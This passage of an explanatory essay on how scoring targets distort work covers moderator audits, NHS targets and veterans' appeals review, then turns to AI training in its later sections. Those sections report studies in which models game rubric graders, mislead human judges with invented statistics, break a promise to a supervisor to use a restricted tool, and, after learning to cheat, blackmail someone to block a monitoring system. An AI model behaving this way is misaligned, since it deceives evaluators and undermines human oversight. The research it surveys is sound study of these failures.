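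Cognizant's moderators in Phoenix earned a fixed wage, so *w*, the value to a moderator of a slightly higher score, was mostly a better chance of keeping the job. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found that vendors often pay bonuses for meeting performance targets. Where they do, part of *w* is money.

None of this makes a target a mistake. If a unit of scored effort is worth *A* to the platform and a unit of unscored effort is worth *B*, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best reward becomes

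w = (A − g·B) / [1 + r·σ²(1 − g²)]

*r* is the worker's dislike of risk, and σ² is the variance of the luck in his score. The best reward balances the platform's gains against the worker's costs. When *g* is 0.5 and there is no luck in the score, the best reward is 0.5 if the two kinds of effort are equally valuable, even though it halves the unscored effort. If unscored effort is worth twice as much as scored effort, the best reward is zero.

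Luck is a separate reason to limit the reward. When the efforts are equally valuable and r·σ² equals 1, the best reward falls from 0.5 to 0.29 because the worker now bears a risk he can't control. Luck has a large effect on a weekly sample of 50 or 60 decisions, so the formula implies that the consequences should be mild, but vendors put people at risk of losing their jobs.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe a case in which any reward for measured work is harmful. Homeowners rarely offer builders a bonus for finishing on time, even though delays are common and disruptive. If the builder can move attention freely between speed and care, a bonus for speed will draw all of it away from care, and a house built quickly with no care is worth nothing. The best contract then pays a fixed fee, on the assumption that people will do a certain amount of work willingly without a bonus. Moderation is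 a less extreme case, since a correct decision is worth something even from a moderator who never reports a gap in the rules.

Scored and unscored effort can also support each other, in which case *g* is negative. A moderator who studies the policy to improve his score may become better at noticing what it leaves out. If *g* is −0.5, raising *w* from 0 to 1 increases unscored effort from 2 to about 2.67. The effect of a target on unscored effort therefore depends on whether workers have time for both kinds, and the moderators' accounts suggest that most did not.

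The evidence in Holmstrom and Milgrom's article is mainly about which contracts firms choose. For example, electronics companies tended to employ their own sales staff where it was hard to measure each person's sales. That fits the model, but it doesn't show anyone moving effort from unmeasured to measured work.

*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes an eye department at an English hospital that met its target for new appointments by canceling and delaying follow-up appointments, which did not count toward the target. According to a parliamentary committee, 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result, and the true number was probably higher.

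### Crowding around the pass mark

In the multitask model, every unit of scored effort earns the same reward. But a moderator either meets an accuracy target or misses it, so one more correct decision may save his job or make no difference, depending on how close he is to the target.

The following table shows how much a moderator raises his chance of meeting a 95 percent target by improving his true accuracy by one percentage point. The figures are for a week with 55 audited decisions, in which he can make at most two errors and still meet the target.

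| Improvement in true accuracy | Chance of passing before | Chance of passing after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% to 86% | 0.7% | 1.2% | 0.5 points |
| 90% to 91% | 7.7% | 11.7% | 4.0 points |
| 96% to 97% | 62.2% | 77.2% | 15.0 points |
| 99% to 100% | 98.2% | 100% | 1.8 points |

The moderator at 96 percent has about 30 times as much to gain from the same improvement as the one at 85 percent. The weakest moderator, who has the most to learn, may reasonably conclude that there is no point in trying. The best can relax with little risk, or spend some time on unscored duties. Appeals work the same way, since winning back one point can save a moderator with three errors but not one with ten.

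Targets put pressure on people who fall short, but they also give those who exceed them a reason to let their performance slip to the standard. Bevan and Hood call these threshold effects. They studied the English National Health Service in the early 2000s, when the government gave each of its organizations an annual star rating based on about 50 kinds of targets, a few of which counted most. Managers with poor results risked public shaming and dismissal, and Bevan and Hood call the system "targets and terror".

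Reported performance improved. In 2002, 23 percent of patients spent more than four hours in emergency departments, but by the spring of 2004 only 5.3 percent did. At the end of March 2003, almost nobody in England had been waiting more than 12 months for a planned hospital admission. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had similar health services but no star ratings, and there the shares of waiting patients who had waited that long were 10, 16 and 22 percent, respectively.

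The ambulance figures are especially useful because the target existed for years before it counted heavily toward star ratings. From 1996, ambulance services were supposed to reach 75 percent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. In 1999–2000, some managed only 40 percent. The target began to count heavily toward the ratings in 2002–03, and by the end of that year even the worst service reported nearly 70 percent. In the multitask model, this change is a rise in *w* with the measure unchanged.

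Part of that improvement came from inaccurate records. Ambulance response times vary, so a chart of them should slope down fairly smoothly through the eight-minute mark. In some services it spiked at eight minutes instead, which strongly suggests that staff had recorded slightly late arrivals as on time. An official inquiry found that a third of the services had "corrected" their times in this way. There were also strong allegations that some had moved ambulances from the countryside to towns, which would have made urban patients safer and rural ones less safe while raising average performance.

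Emergency departments had a milder peak at four hours. Hospitals kept some patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within the limit. In 2004–05, hospitals reported dealing with 96 percent of patients within four hours, but only 77 percent of surveyed patients said they had been dealt with in that time.

Two years earlier, however, the survey figure had been 69 percent. False records can't easily explain an eight-point rise in what patients themselves reported, so some of the improvement was probably real. Bevan and Hood more cautiously conclude that nobody knows how much of the overall improvement was genuine, because the government never audited the figures systematically. *Goodhart's law* suggests that this kind of omission can occur because authorities want to show that their targets have been met, and may overlook manipulation.

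Bevan and Hood point out that basing next year's target on this year's results, the obvious remedy for threshold effects, can keep good performers working hard but also gives everyone a reason not to do too well. Wise Soviet factory directors exceeded the plan by 5 percent and never by 25. No moderator has described holding back for this reason. Few could have done so safely with a 98 percent target, because a moderator who is right 99 percent of the time still misses it in about one week in ten.

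### The defense of random audits

A defender of accuracy targets can fairly reply that hospitals and ambulance services produced their own figures, while someone else marked the moderators' decisions. The defense goes as follows:

1. Facebook chooses the decisions for audit at random.
2. Moderators cannot tell which decisions an auditor will check.
3. The auditor applies the policy.
4. Therefore, the only way to score well is to decide well.

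According to Newton, the first premise was true at Phoenix, and the second follows from it as long as nobody leaks the sample. Together they rule out an important kind of gaming, in which people improve their work only while it is being measured. English emergency departments knew in advance when the government would measure their waiting times, and doctors reported that many hospitals brought in extra staff and canceled operations for that period. A moderator at Phoenix who worked carefully for only one week a year would have gained very little, because his score depended on his decisions throughout the year.

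The third premise is usually true. When a post is clear and the auditor is competent, a moderator's easiest way to earn the point is to look at the post and apply the rule. The defense therefore succeeds for most posts, so accuracy targets do not always produce gaming.

But auditors sometimes misread the policy, and random selection doesn't correct for that. Suppose a site's auditors all misread one rule, which affects 3 percent of posts. A moderator who follows the policy perfectly will average 97 percent, while a colleague who shares the misreading can score 100. With a 98 percent target and 55 audited decisions, the moderator who follows the policy passes in about half of all weeks. If the vendor makes the sample four times as large, to be fairer, his chance of passing drops to about 21 percent, because a larger sample tends to bring his score closer to his 97 percent average.

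A 98 percent target allows errors on only 2 percent of posts, so a group as small as 3 percent of posts can decide who passes. The higher the target, the more a moderator's job depends on the posts where the defense is weakest.

Facebook employees rechecked some of the auditors' marks, which should have corrected some misreadings. If Facebook had rechecked enough of them, and its employees had known the policy well, the third premise would have been close to true. The conclusion still wouldn't follow, because the argument also depends on the assumptions that an auditor's mark is final and that the score covers everything Facebook needs from a moderator.

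Auditors' marks were not final, and moderators could dispute them. Random selection keeps the sample secret only until the auditor has marked it. After that, a moderator knows which errors count against him and can put all his energy into disputing those few. Some error marks are wrong, so he may deserve to win. But if he wins by persistence or intimidation, his score rises without any improvement in his decisions, which defenders of random selection say cannot happen.

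The score also left out part of the job, which was reporting gaps in the rules to Facebook. Facebook sampled only decisions about posts, so an audit could not catch a question that a moderator never sent. A moderator who stopped reporting gaps would lose no points, and might gain some from the time he saved. Even if auditors checked every decision and every mark was correct and final, the score would still reward him for leaving that work undone.

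## A randomized test of quality review in veterans' appeals

Nobody appears to have published an experiment on whether auditing content moderators improves their decisions. In *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a paper from Meta, Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) review the research on measuring moderation quality and propose a way to check a platform's accuracy figures against its own appeal records. Their paper is theoretical and reports no results. They cite an experiment on veterans' benefits that compared reviewers' verdicts with later appeals on the same cases.

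The US Board of Veterans' Appeals hears appeals from veterans who dispute the Department of Veterans Affairs' (VA) decisions on their claims, most of which are for disability compensation. For years, the Board's staff reviewed a random sample of its judges' decisions, and the Board published the share without errors as its accuracy rate. Veterans who lost could appeal to the Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims, which is independent of both the Board and the VA. Researchers could therefore compare reviewed decisions with unreviewed ones and check the reviewers' judgments against the court's, neither of which outsiders have ever been able to do at Facebook.

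### How the Board reviewed its judges

*Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) analyzed nearly 600,000 cases from 2002 to 2016. For most of that time, the Board randomly selected 5 to 10 percent of draft decisions for review by a team of full-time staff attorneys. When the attorneys found a legal error, they wrote a memorandum to the judge, who could correct the draft before the Board issued it. The program was meant to measure accuracy and reduce the number of decisions the court reversed.

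Because attorneys reviewed a random sample of drafts, the reviewed and unreviewed cases should have been about equally difficult and come from the same mix of judges. If review worked, fewer of the reviewed decisions should have had problems in court. At a 5 percent review rate, the reviewed group would contain about 30,000 decisions, so chance is unlikely to have hidden a large effect.

The comparison can't detect every benefit, though, because all the judges worked under the program. If the prospect of review made them more careful with every draft, or a memorandum taught a judge to avoid the same mistake later, the unreviewed decisions would have improved too. The experiment therefore tests whether review fixed the decisions that the attorneys reviewed, but not whether the Board was better off with the program than without it.

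### What the court made of reviewed decisions

Ho and colleagues found that review had no appreciable effect on appeals or reversals. In *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, an article for general readers from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), Ho and co-author David Marcus, a law professor, reported that veterans were about as likely to appeal a decision the attorneys had found free of error as one nobody had reviewed.

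The Board had been reporting an accuracy rate of 91 to 95 percent. But when veterans appealed decisions that the attorneys had passed, the court reversed or remanded three quarters of them (a remanded case goes back to the Board for more work or a new decision). The attorneys found defective reasoning only one sixth as often as the court did in the same decisions.

A reported accuracy of 94 percent means that the attorneys found errors in only 6 percent of drafts, which partly explains why review did so little. Suppose that the court would have returned 75 percent of appealed decisions without any review, and that judges corrected every draft the attorneys objected to so well that the court returned none of them. The other 94 percent of drafts would have gone out unchanged, so the court would still have returned 0.94 × 75, or about 70.5 percent, a drop of only 4.5 percentage points.

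Appealed cases are not typical, so the three-quarters figure does not mean that three quarters of all the decisions the attorneys passed were defective. A veteran who won has little reason to appeal, and one who lost is more likely to appeal if a lawyer sees a flaw in the decision. According to The Federal Lawyer (2015), veterans appealed 3,673 of the Board's 10,143 denials in 2013, or about 36 percent.

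But the reported accuracy rate looks too high even after allowing for selection in which denials were appealed. If veterans appealed 36 percent of the denials that the attorneys had passed, and the court returned three quarters of those, 27 percent of the passed denials came back. Even if every unappealed denial was flawless, that is three times the highest error rate the Board reported. The 27 percent is only a rough estimate, because the figures come from different sources and the Board's rate also covered decisions in the veteran's favor.

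The other two findings don't have this problem. In the randomized comparison, veterans in both groups chose whether to appeal. The one-sixth figure compares the attorneys with the court on the same decisions, although the court had the advantage of hearing from a party who was trying to find mistakes.

### Why the attorneys found so few errors

Ho and colleagues argue that the program was ineffective "likely by design", because meeting the accuracy measure conflicted with correcting errors. Each error an attorney recorded gave a judge the chance to fix a decision but lowered the accuracy rate that the Board reported to Congress. In Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans’ Claims System* (2019), Ho adds that performance measures affected the agency's funding.

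The researchers base this account on interviews with officials and on internal records, some obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. The VA's general counsel had questioned the accuracy rate in 2010 because the court was returning so many decisions. In 2017, about 100 staff attorneys told congressional committees that they had lost confidence in the Board's management, and blamed higher production quotas and poor training for inaccurate decisions. The following year the Board's output rose by 62 percent, from 52,661 cases to 85,288, yet it reported an accuracy rate of 94 percent. One judge told the researchers that he now had to sign decisions he would never have signed in earlier years, although the judges as a group may have kept up their standards.

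David Ames, a co-author of the study, used to run the Board's Office of Quality Review. He told Stanford News that some of its most talented attorneys had been producing "an essentially arbitrary number". By then he had left for a law firm, where he directed appellate work. *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, by Ames, Handan-Nader and the same two colleagues, concludes that the Board used the program to mollify Congress with an appearance of accuracy.

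There is strong evidence that the Board counted errors leniently, but weaker evidence that it did so to please Congress, partly because Congress's own auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), had encouraged a narrower count. GAO objected in *Veterans' Benefits* (2002) that the Board's measure understated its accuracy. By the time of GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2005), the Board had stopped counting errors that could not lead the court to reverse or remand a decision. That change makes sense if the aim is to predict what the court will do, but it should have brought the attorneys' verdicts closer to the court's, and they remained far apart.

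Later testimony to a House subcommittee about a new GAO review of the program helps explain the gap (Curda, 2023, *VA Disability Benefits*). Board officials had told GAO that their attorneys must respect the judges' discretion and therefore looked only for "undebatable" errors. But about three quarters of the court's reasons for remanding cases were that the Board had not explained its findings adequately. Whether an explanation is adequate is nearly always debatable, so the attorneys' standard would have excluded many of the flaws the court cited most often.

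The procedure also made it harder to report an error than to report none. When an attorney thought a draft contained an error, most of the team and its chief had to agree before they could tell the judge. Curda describes no similar vote on the drafts an attorney passed. An inspector general's report describes the same imbalance in a different part of the VA, the agency that makes the first decision on claims. According to GovForum, a second specialist there checked that the errors reviewers found were real, but this did not catch errors the first reviewer had missed. Double-checking only the errors can raise an organization's accuracy rate but cannot lower it.

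### The Board's reply and GAO's findings

The Board mainly objects that a remand doesn't prove its decision was bad. In its comments on Curda's testimony, it points out that most cases come back through the court's clerk without a judge's ruling, after the veteran and the VA have agreed to a remand. The law may also have changed since the Board decided the case. The court reverses only one or two dozen decisions a year, out of 7,000 to 9,000 appeals, and veterans appeal fewer than 8 percent of the Board's decisions.

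The first of these points has some merit, because a remand usually means that the Board must explain itself better or gather more evidence, and the veteran may still lose. The court's decision, like an auditor's, is therefore not a definitive test of whether the Board was right. But court officials told GAO that when the VA agrees to a remand, it is generally acknowledging a factual or legal mistake or a need for more information. And the 92 percent includes veterans who got what they asked for.

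Even if many remands were unnecessary, that wouldn't explain the experiment's result. The program was meant to reduce remands, and the court was just as demanding with decisions that hadn't gone through quality review.

GAO also found that one official calculated the accuracy rate and nobody checked the result. The Board had lost the original data for two of the four years that GAO examined, so GAO could not verify the rates for those years. Judges were free to ignore the attorneys' memoranda, and the Board did not track whether they corrected the errors before veterans received the decisions.

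GAO did not find that the Board had falsified its accuracy rate, and the Board's narrow miss in 2022 suggests that it hadn't, at least that year. The goal was 92 percent. Under the newer of the Board's two appeal procedures, attorneys found errors in 144 of 1,779 drafts, so 91.9 percent were error-free. The Board would have met its goal with two fewer flawed drafts, and an agency willing to adjust individual results could easily have changed two.

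The court's view of appealed decisions had not improved. From 2019 to 2022 it returned all or part of more than 80 percent of the cases that veterans appealed.

The Board has since made some of the changes GAO asked for. According to GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023), a page that tracks the agency's recommendations, the Board adopted a written procedure in December 2024 requiring a second official to certify the calculation. Judges now have ten days to reply to a memorandum and say whether they will correct the error. Board officials said most do. The Board also renamed the accuracy rate the "quality assurance rate", which is a weaker claim and easier to defend.

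Two of GAO's recommendations were still open at its last updates, in March 2025. For one, the Board had hired a consultant to study why errors and remands occur but had not produced the plan GAO wanted. The Board rejected the other, which was to study whether its judges decide similar cases consistently, because it saw this as a threat to their independence. *H.R. 6698* (2025), a bill introduced in Congress that December, would require the Board to identify the causes of remands in its annual report.

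None of these changes addresses the main weakness in the experiment's results, the attorneys' standard. If the attorneys don't flag the flaws that lead to remands, a judge can comply with every memorandum and still issue decisions that the court will return.

### Signs that review can help

Review may still be useful even though one program failed. Most of the judges and attorneys in GAO's discussion groups found the Board's memoranda, training and monthly summaries of errors generally helpful. Decisions on issues outside the Board's jurisdiction fell from about 20 percent of recorded errors in 2020 and 2021 to 4 percent in 2022. Training may have caused the drop, but Board officials didn't know the reason, and it can't be determined without a comparison group.

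The Social Security Administration, which also decides many disability claims, used reviews to find out which errors were common among its judges and which were peculiar to one judge. Its analysts gave feedback to judges who kept making the same mistake. Since 2011, judges have also been able to look up why their earlier decisions were sent back and take training on that point. This seems a better use of a reviewer's time than calculating a single rate. But Curda presents the approach as good practice without giving figures on whether decisions improved, so it is weaker evidence than the Board's experiment.

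Another possibility is financial penalties, which *Getting it right the first time* considers as a way to improve disability benefit assessments. Their effect would depend on who counts the errors. If the Board had paid a fine for each error its own attorneys recorded, it would have had even more reason to record few errors. A fine for each remand would have been harder to avoid, although it might have led the VA to contest cases that it now agrees to send back.

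The best evidence of improvement under pressure still comes from English hospitals, where patients as well as managers reported shorter waits after the government began enforcing its targets. But waiting times are much easier to check than the quality of a legal decision or a content moderator's judgment.

### From judges to moderators

The Board's experience weakens the defense of random audits. Its attorneys reviewed a random sample of drafts, and its judges could not have known which ones would be chosen, yet the resulting rate poorly predicted what an outside court would find.

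The audits of moderators had the same imbalance in double-checking, since moderators had no reason to appeal when an auditor wrongly passed a decision. But Facebook's own employees re-audited some of the auditors' marks, while the Board's program had no outside check until a veteran went to court.

The finding about leniency is harder to apply to content moderation. The Board's attorneys overlooked anything debatable, but Cognizant's auditors marked moderators wrong for choosing a different reason code for a correct removal. The Board also reported accuracy rates above 90 percent year after year, while Phoenix and Tampa kept missing their targets. If vendors' scores were misleading, general leniency among auditors was probably not the cause.

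Judges also had less at stake than moderators, since a judge could disregard a memorandum, while a moderator could lose his job over a few errors. Board officials told GAO that judges asked them to reconsider about one error a month, when the attorneys were finding errors in at least 12 drafts a month. Moderators in Tampa and Dublin argued with their auditors daily. This may be because people dispute error marks more over the consequences than over being corrected, though judges and moderators differ in many other ways.

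For the same reason, the experiment provides no evidence that judges learned to predict their reviewers, since they had little to gain from doing so. The pressure to produce a good number fell mainly on the Board as an institution. The Board is more like Cognizant, which marked its own moderators and reported the result to its client, than like Miguel.

The Board's attorneys also reviewed decisions while they were still drafts, so their reviews could improve the decisions in the sample. Facebook's vendors audited decisions that moderators had already made, so any benefit would have had to come mostly from moderators learning from their errors or taking more care. The Board's experiment could not detect those effects.

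To measure those effects, a vendor would have to randomize moderators instead of posts. It could assign some teams to frequent audits with penalties and others to feedback alone, then have outside reviewers judge a sample of each team's decisions without knowing which team made them.

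## AI models that learn the grader instead of the standard

AI researchers can train copies of one model under different graders and compare what each copy learns. No vendor is known to have run the close equivalent with moderators, which would be to assign them at random to different auditors. Because of experiments like the researchers', there is now better evidence about how scoring changes AI models' behavior than about how it changed moderators' behavior.

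### How training on grades works

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it further through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several responses to the same prompt and a grader scores each one. The training software then adjusts the model to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely and responses like the low-scoring ones less likely. This cycle can repeat hundreds or thousands of times.

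In one common version, the adjustment depends on how each response compares with the others in its group:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

If four responses score 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, the average is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.21, so the advantages are about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. The software makes the first response more likely and the last one less likely. The formula uses only the scores, so if the first response got its 0.9 by misleading the grader, the software reinforces it as strongly as if it had been right.

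People are too slow and expensive to score every response. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers ask people to compare a limited number of responses, then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict their preferences and use it to score responses. A newer method uses a rubric, a written list of criteria for each prompt. Another AI model marks each criterion as met or not met, and the score is the weighted share of criteria met. If the criteria are worth 5, 3 and 2 points, a response that meets only the first and third gets a score of 0.7. Rubric scoring is the closest match to content moderation, because both involve judging individual cases against written rules.

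### The argument from moderation

The moderators' experience suggests this argument about models:

1. Training rewards the grader's approval.
2. The grader's approval sometimes differs from the standard the developer has in mind.
3. A capable model can learn where they differ.
4. Therefore, training a model to pass audits will produce some behavior that satisfies the grader but not the standard.

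Training rewards approval almost by definition, since the formula uses the grader's score. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, which limits how much any score can change it. A response that fools the grader used in training also may not fool whoever audits the model later.

The other two premises need evidence. So does the step to the conclusion, because a model that can learn the difference may not learn it. Learning the standard might be easier, or the behavior that fools the grader might never occur in training.

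### How graders differ from the standard

Human graders often disagree. In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labelers chose the better of two summaries. They agreed with one another 72 percent of the time and with the researchers about 73 percent of the time. Random guessing would have produced 50 percent agreement. If labelers choose each side equally often, 72 percent agreement is a kappa of 0.44. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports nearly the same agreement between labelers, 72.6 percent.

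Developers also choose labelers much as vendors judged Miguel. For the 2022 study, OpenAI compared candidates' judgments with its researchers' and set a soft cutoff of 75 percent agreement, both on ranking responses and on flagging sensitive text. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the field, lists agreement with other labelers and with experts as the standard screening criteria. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests calibration tasks and periodic audits for labelers whose judgments change over time. A labeler who wants to keep the work therefore has some of the same reasons as a moderator to predict the checker's judgment, although this is an inference from the incentives.

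People are also inconsistent with themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. In one dataset, the median annotator gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of these pairs, and in another, the median annotator did so on about a third. Some of these differences may have been justified, since the prompts were similar but not identical.

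But a model can only benefit from grading mistakes that consistently go in the same direction. Random mistakes would mostly cancel out over thousands of grades, so disagreement alone doesn't establish that there is a gap for a model to exploit.

OpenAI's 2022 study had a systematic difference of this kind. The labelers who produced the training data put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, while those who did the final evaluation put truthfulness and harmlessness first.

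AI graders make systematic mistakes too. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared several graders with a panel of three stronger models. GPT-4o-mini, a cheap grader, agreed with the panel's majority on 75.8 percent of the criteria for science questions. It gave undeserved credit on 19.8 percent and withheld deserved credit on 4.4 percent. GPT-OSS-120B, which costs more to run, agreed on 92.1 percent, and it also erred mostly by giving undeserved credit.

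The graders tended to make three kinds of mistake, in similar proportions. They passed responses that met only part of a criterion, read claims into responses that never made them, or accepted responses that were on the right topic but missed the specific point. These mistakes are easy to exploit, because a response that mentions everything and commits to little would do well with such a grader.

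### When approval outruns correctness

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, a 2019 OpenAI paper, warns that models are "incentivized to exploit" the quirks of the labeling process, and that it is dangerous to evaluate a model with the same people whose labels trained it.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens with real people. They used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. People then judged the model's responses from before and after training, without knowing which were which. The 35 people who judged the answers had three minutes per answer, and the 10 students who judged the programs had ten minutes per program.

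The three training runs used different scores. Two runs scored answers to questions, one with a reward model that imitated people's judgments of arguments like these and the other with a reward model from a public website where users compare chatbots. In the third, a program scored a point if it passed the two simplest tests available. The researchers chose this rule because people in a pilot study had checked programs with only two or three simple tests of their own.

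| Training | Rise in approval | Wrong responses approved, before | Wrong responses approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. People approved more responses mainly because they became worse at spotting the wrong ones, even though the researchers paid them more for correct judgments. The people judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work but still made more mistakes.

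The trained model's faulty programs were harder to read and often passed all of the evaluators' tests, which the model had never seen. It supported its wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments than before. When Wen and colleagues instead trained a model on whether its responses were actually correct, it became more accurate, and its mistakes misled people far less often. This suggests that the score caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

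The models were small and are now old, and people with more time would have caught more errors. But three minutes is long compared with the time moderators had in Phoenix, where Miguel had less than 30 seconds.

### Exploiting written rubrics

Rubrics should help, because specific criteria leave a grader less room for personal taste. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on medical and science questions with either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 rounds, they examined the criteria for which the model had just begun to get credit. They counted a credit as false only if all three models on a panel rejected it.

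| Grader used in training | False credits in medicine | False credits in science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak grader, the model was by the end mostly learning how to get credit it didn't deserve. Larger models showed the same pattern on the medical questions. The strong grader removed most, but not all, of the problem.

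A better grader also couldn't make up for what the rubrics left out. Judges who used the rubric preferred responses from the model trained with the strong grader, while judges who assessed overall quality without a rubric preferred the original model's. The trained model's responses were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Similarly, Facebook removed the Vietnam War photograph because its rules were flawed, not because people misapplied them.

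*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tracked the same process on questions the model had not trained on. In the medical run, scores from the training grader and a stronger grader rose together until about round 240, when the stronger grader's score peaked at 31.2 percent. It then fell while the training grader's score kept rising to 72 percent. In science, the stronger grader's score fell about 22 points from its peak. Even if the stronger grader was biased, a constant bias can't explain why its score fell while the training grader's rose.

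In the early rounds, the model raised its score by giving better answers, as most moderators presumably did while they were learning the policy. The argument from moderation therefore supports only the conclusion that training produces *some* behavior aimed at the grader. How much depends on how good the grader is and how long training continues. Developers still have a reason to use a weak grader, since the stronger one in this study cost 20 times as much.

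In both studies, researchers had to infer the grader's weaknesses. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted the weaknesses themselves. They biased the grader toward particular words, a particular layout, phrases of blessing, or self-praise, and tested each bias on a set of medical questions and a set of general instructions. The model learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight combinations, after 68 to 478 training rounds. When the grader rewarded self-praise on medical questions, the model's score on a separate medical test fell to 36.1, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without the planted bias.

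Models have also learned to praise themselves without anyone planting the bias. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a training run in which responses earned credit by asserting that they were correct or met the rubric. When the researchers searched for such claims and had a model regrade the flagged responses, with instructions not to reward a claim alone, the average score dropped from 0.83 to 0.42.

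### A changed-reading test for models

These studies show that models learn behavior that suits a grader, but they don't show whether the models would change that behavior if the grader changed. The changed-reading test checks this for moderators. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) ran a version of it on OpenAI's o3 model in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*.

The researchers, from OpenAI and the testing organization Apollo Research, made two copies of the model and trained each on a set of invented documents. According to one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. The other set reversed the two. Each copy then faced a task that it could not finish without a restricted tool, and had to promise a supervisor that it would not use the tool.

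The copy whose documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task broke its promise 87 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the other copy. This test is stricter than the changed-reading test because the developer's wishes also changed, in the opposite direction from the grader's rewards. A model that followed its developer would have broken the promise more often in the second case.

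A version of o3 from earlier in training showed a much smaller difference, 40 percent against 24, so the sensitivity to the grader seems to have grown as training continued. Both versions came from before OpenAI gave the model any safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that the public used. But safety training may not remove the problem. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) points out that a model could get through such training by tracking what the feedback rewards instead of adopting the intended standard.

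### When reward hacking spreads

A model is reward hacking when it raises its score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. This is the same as gaming an accuracy score, except that the model may also learn to misbehave in other situations. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks then misbehaved in unrelated situations.

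In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) built an open version of that experiment at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They gave a version of Meta's Llama 103 programming problems with incorrect tests that an honest solution would fail. The instructions hinted at ways to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests could run. After only 24 rounds of training, the models that learned to cheat were doing so nearly every time.

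The researchers then put the models in situations unrelated to programming tests. In one, a model could blackmail someone to stop the company from installing a system that would monitor it. In another, a trading assistant could frame a human colleague for breaking the law, which would lead the firm to expand its AI program. An automated auditor also tested the models in 101 other scenarios. Models that had learned to cheat behaved worse overall, while those that had never discovered the cheats showed no such change.

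In some runs, Jose and Stastny reduced the spread by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this case. Those models cheated just as readily, but elsewhere they behaved about as well as models that had never learned to cheat. This is probably because a model trained to break a rule learns something about rule-breaking in general, while one trained to do what its instructions allow does not. Another team tried to replicate the result and found no measurable benefit from such instructions, so the remedy may depend on the model or the setup.

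Learning to game one test can make a model behave worse elsewhere, but this doesn't always happen and may not be typical. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4o that was trained on examples of reward hacking and gave no misaligned responses on the study's main measure. However, an internal signal that the researchers associate with misbehavior was stronger in this model than in a comparison model.

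The accounts of moderators contain no similar pattern. Nobody has suggested that moderators who skipped posts to save time became more likely to commit unrelated misconduct, such as blackmail.

### Memorized rules and explained reasons

Rubrics can reward a model for shortcuts, much as audits rewarded moderators for memorized rulings. Many criteria, such as a requirement that a response be well organized, are generic and appear with thousands of prompts. Yang, Guo and colleagues point out that a model could satisfy that criterion by opening every answer with a tidy list, whatever the list contained.

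They tested this explanation by removing a random part of each rubric in each round, so that no criterion was always worth points. With about half the criteria removed, the stronger grader's average score late in the science run was 57.4 percent, compared with 50.4 percent when the rubric never changed. The score still fell by 16.4 points from its peak, so a fixed list of criteria was only part of the problem.

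Anthropic has a different worry about narrow rules, which is what they teach a model about itself. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, gives the example of a rule that Claude should always recommend professional help when someone discusses an emotional topic. If training enforced the rule even where it didn't serve the person, Claude might come to see itself as something that "cares more about covering myself" than about the person's needs. The moderator who removed the Declaration of Independence was similarly covered, because no auditor could fault him under the rule as written.

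Anthropic's earlier constitution was a list of standalone principles. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) explains that the company now gives reasons because a model needs to understand why its developers want something in order to handle new situations well.

The example about professional help is an argument rather than an experiment, but Jose and Stastny's results support part of it, because the same cheating had different effects depending on how the instructions framed it. Their study also shows that explaining something to a model may not be enough. They trained a model on about 56,000 invented documents explaining that reward hacking was acceptable because it helps developers find flaws. The model then defended this view in conversation, even when challenged. After it learned to cheat, however, it behaved worse in unrelated situations than cheating models that had never seen the documents.

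This result shows that a model can repeat the reasons for a rule without those reasons governing what it learns next. The same may be true of a moderator who can recite the policy. The result doesn't refute Anthropic's approach, though. The documents had to overcome an association between cheating and bad behavior that the model had already learned. In a separate test, documents that created a new association did shape later behavior as intended.

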